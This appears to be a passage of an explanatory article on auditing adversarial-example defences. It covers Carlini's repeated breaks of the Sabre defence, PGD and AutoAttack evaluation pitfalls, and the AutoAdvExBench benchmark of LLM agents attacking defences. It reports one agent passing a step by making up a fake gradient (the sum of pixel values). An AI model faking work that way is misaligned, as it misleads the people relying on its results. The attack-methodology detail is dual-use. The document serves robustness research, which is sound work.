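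They replied that harmful changes exist in theory within the 0.5 budget, but that no attack is guaranteed to find them. They therefore conceded that the 93% measured how well the attack searched rather than how robust the defence was. An attacker doesn't need to search anyway, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image grey.

The comparison with earlier work was also flawed. Diallo and Patras reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, where it normally reaches around 90%. They had trained this baseline against 7 steps of PGD instead of the usual 40, and its weakness made Sabre's improvement look much larger.

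To show how easy such checks are, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and it identified the first two problems. He had told it which paragraph or figure to look at, so this did not test whether a language model could review the paper unaided.

### One line, then three revisions

The numbers were due to how the code handled Sabre's filter. Diallo and Patras had wrapped the filter in BPDA, so the attack treated it as if it returned its input unchanged. They said they did this to guarantee a gradient however the filter was implemented. But the filter was already differentiable, as they stressed in their paper, so the wrapper replaced a useful gradient with a poor one.

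Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 brought it to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was also 0%.

Diallo and Patras accepted this result and changed the code. Carlini broke the new version, and the same thing happened twice more.

| Version of the code | What was wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
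|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Remove the wrapper | 0% |
| Second | Rounding step with a backward slope | Wrap the rounding in BPDA | 0% |
| Third, late May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with zero slope | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Unexplained | Reverse the direction of each PGD step | 4% |

The second version rounded pixel values before filtering them, a step that the paper had not mentioned. The designers tried to make the rounding differentiable, but for a scaled pixel value x their function returned

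⌊x⌋ − e·x, plus 1 when x is far enough above ⌊x⌋

Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down and e is a small constant. The slope between jumps is −e, although the output rises with x over longer distances. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny negative slope makes every step go in the wrong direction.

On MNIST, this version rounded every pixel to black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. The rounding explains the low rate, since an attacker who can change a pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move a black pixel past the halfway point. Earlier work had reported a 13% success rate against black-and-white rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add nothing. When Carlini rounded to the nearest 0.1 instead, the attack succeeded every time. For CIFAR-10, he tested this version on a model he trained himself, because the designers had not yet released one.

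The third version changed about 300 lines and came with a trained model, which appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini broke it the day it was completed. He removed the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and restored it for the final test.

The fourth version had no rounding. Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras said this was the code behind the published experiments, though they had earlier called rounding necessary and said they had left it out by accident. Ordinary PGD raised its accuracy to 100%, while the paper had reported 93%, so this code did not reproduce the paper either. Carlini does not know why the gradients pointed backwards, which makes this the least well understood of the four breaks. He says the designers would not check the adversarial examples he sent them, but a third party with the code and the images could confirm the break in minutes.

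### Steps, restarts and samples

Too few PGD steps made the ensemble of Pang and colleagues look more robust than it was, and too few EOT samples did the same for DRIFT. An auditor should keep doubling the number of steps and samples until accuracy stops falling, and designers should publish the accuracy at every setting tested instead of at only one.

Restarts matter most when the search often gets stuck. If a random starting point leads to an adversarial example 10% of the time, ten independent starts find at least one 65% of the time, and fifty do so 99.5% of the time. But no number of restarts would have helped against Sabre's second version, because the gradient pointed the wrong way from every start. A flat curve shows that the attack has converged, but an attack can converge without finding adversarial examples that exist.

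Raising ε, the limit on how much an attack may change each pixel, can reveal a faulty attack. If accuracy levels off above zero even when the limit allows any image, the attack is broken and its result at 8/255 is also unreliable. A fall to zero is weaker evidence that the attack works, because a poor attack may succeed with large changes but miss small ones that would also fool the classifier.

The Sabre paper correctly notes that PGD keeps changing an image after it has fooled the classifier, so an attack with many steps can end on an image that the classifier gets right. The remedy is to save the first image that fools the classifier. Extra steps can then never raise the measured accuracy of a defence without randomness.

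### Why a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence

Diallo and Patras also tested Sabre with AutoAttack, and wrote that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. By "adaptive" they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside their paper's scope. Carlini objected that an attack can be adaptive only in relation to a particular defence. He also pointed out that Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, "see AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary".

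AutoAttack treats the defended model as a function that turns images into scores, and relies on several assumptions about it. Three of its four attacks work only if the function has a useful gradient. All four count an attack as successful when another class outscores the correct one. The standard version is designed for models that give the same image the same scores every time, and the version for randomised defences uses a fixed number of samples.

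AutoAttack compares adversarially trained networks well because they meet these conditions. Sabre's code, by contrast, did not supply a useful gradient, dummy classes changed what counts as an error, and the noise in DIGN was probably too much for 20 samples to average out. Square Attack partly guards against the missing gradient because it doesn't use one, but its 5,000 queries are few for a search over thousands of pixel values. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore enough to refute an unfamiliar design's claim to robustness, but high accuracy mostly shows that nobody has yet attacked the design properly.

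Diallo and Patras argued that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini replied that a white-box threat model already includes those attacks, because an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. They were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well agents do this.

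They started from 612,495 research papers and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence. They then narrowed these by hand to 211 that described a defence, had public code and were different enough from one another. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 real defences from a 2020 self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear for teaching.

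The agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers divided the task into four steps.

1. Get the defended model to take an image and return class probabilities.
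2. Make that calculation differentiable.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to PGD.

A second version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported better results at the ICML conference that July. The table combines results from both versions, and the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the earlier one.

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
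|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best set of agents | 37% | 87% |

Much of the gap between the columns comes from software problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations, and in 20 of those it never completed the first step. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that release did not have. Leaving out those 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%.

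The agents also never correctly worked out how to fix the problem when a defence masked its gradients, which is the most important skill for adaptive attacks. In one case the agent completed the second step by making up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. On this evidence, the 2020 view was still largely right about hard cases in early 2025 but wrong about simple, readable ones.

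The 37% also needs qualifying because the highest possible score is probably less than 100%, though nobody knows by how much. Some of the 51 defences may be robust, since the set includes at least one form of adversarial training. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, would count as broken only if its accuracy fell from 73.71% to below 46.84%.

### Contamination and newer models

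Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, so a language model's training data may have included those attacks. Carlini and colleagues were not very worried about this, because the success rates were low and giving the model the published attack paper hardly improved them.

Both reasons applied better to the models of early 2025 than to later ones. A description of the attack would not help an agent that cannot get the code to run, but a more capable agent might copy the attack from it. The teaching versions had been public since 2020, so contamination could also have inflated the 87% more than the 37%. The agents' logs are now online as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, and future models may be trained on them. Testing a model on defences published after its training ended would be a cleaner test.

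The newest model named in the July 2025 results is Claude Opus 4. Several generations of stronger models have followed it, so 37% is probably far too low an estimate of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### What cheap attackers would change

Attacks by the early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, or about $40 to $280 for all 75. At those prices a designer could run several agents before submitting a paper, and reviewers could run their own. Such checks could have helped the reviewers at IEEE S&P. Carlini notes that the conference had also accepted a defence with a flawed evaluation the year before Sabre.

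An agent's successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can check that the images stay within the budget and that the classifier gets them wrong. A failed attack is little evidence that the defence works unless it can be seen from the logs that the agent ran the code properly and obtained useful gradients. Designers could make failures more informative by releasing trained weights and code that runs on current software. Fewer than a quarter of the 211 papers on the benchmark's shortlist had code that ran.

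When an agent's attacks are easy to run, a designer can keep adjusting a defence until the agent fails to break it. This selects for whatever defeats that agent, so the defence may seem stronger than it is. The final audit should therefore come from an agent or a person the designer has not tested against.

### NIST's guidance

The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to attacks and mitigations, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, in which models take actions as well as answer questions. The draft builds on an earlier series that covers classifiers in detail.

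In the March 2025 edition of that series, NIST (2025) advised using strong adaptive attacks to test every defence against adversarial examples. It named three kinds of defence that had proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. It also warned that all three reduce accuracy and require more computation, and called robustness without a loss of accuracy an open problem.

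Smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training are the easiest defences to audit, because the first two come with a proof to check and the third leaves the gradient intact. NIST loosely described detectors as just as hard to build as other defences. Tramèr's proof shows only that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations half as large as the detector does, with no limit on computing time.

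The same edition describes attacks that none of these audits would cover. Researchers examined 4,600 webpage samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients or any other optimisation. Such edits can change pixel values by far more than 8/255.
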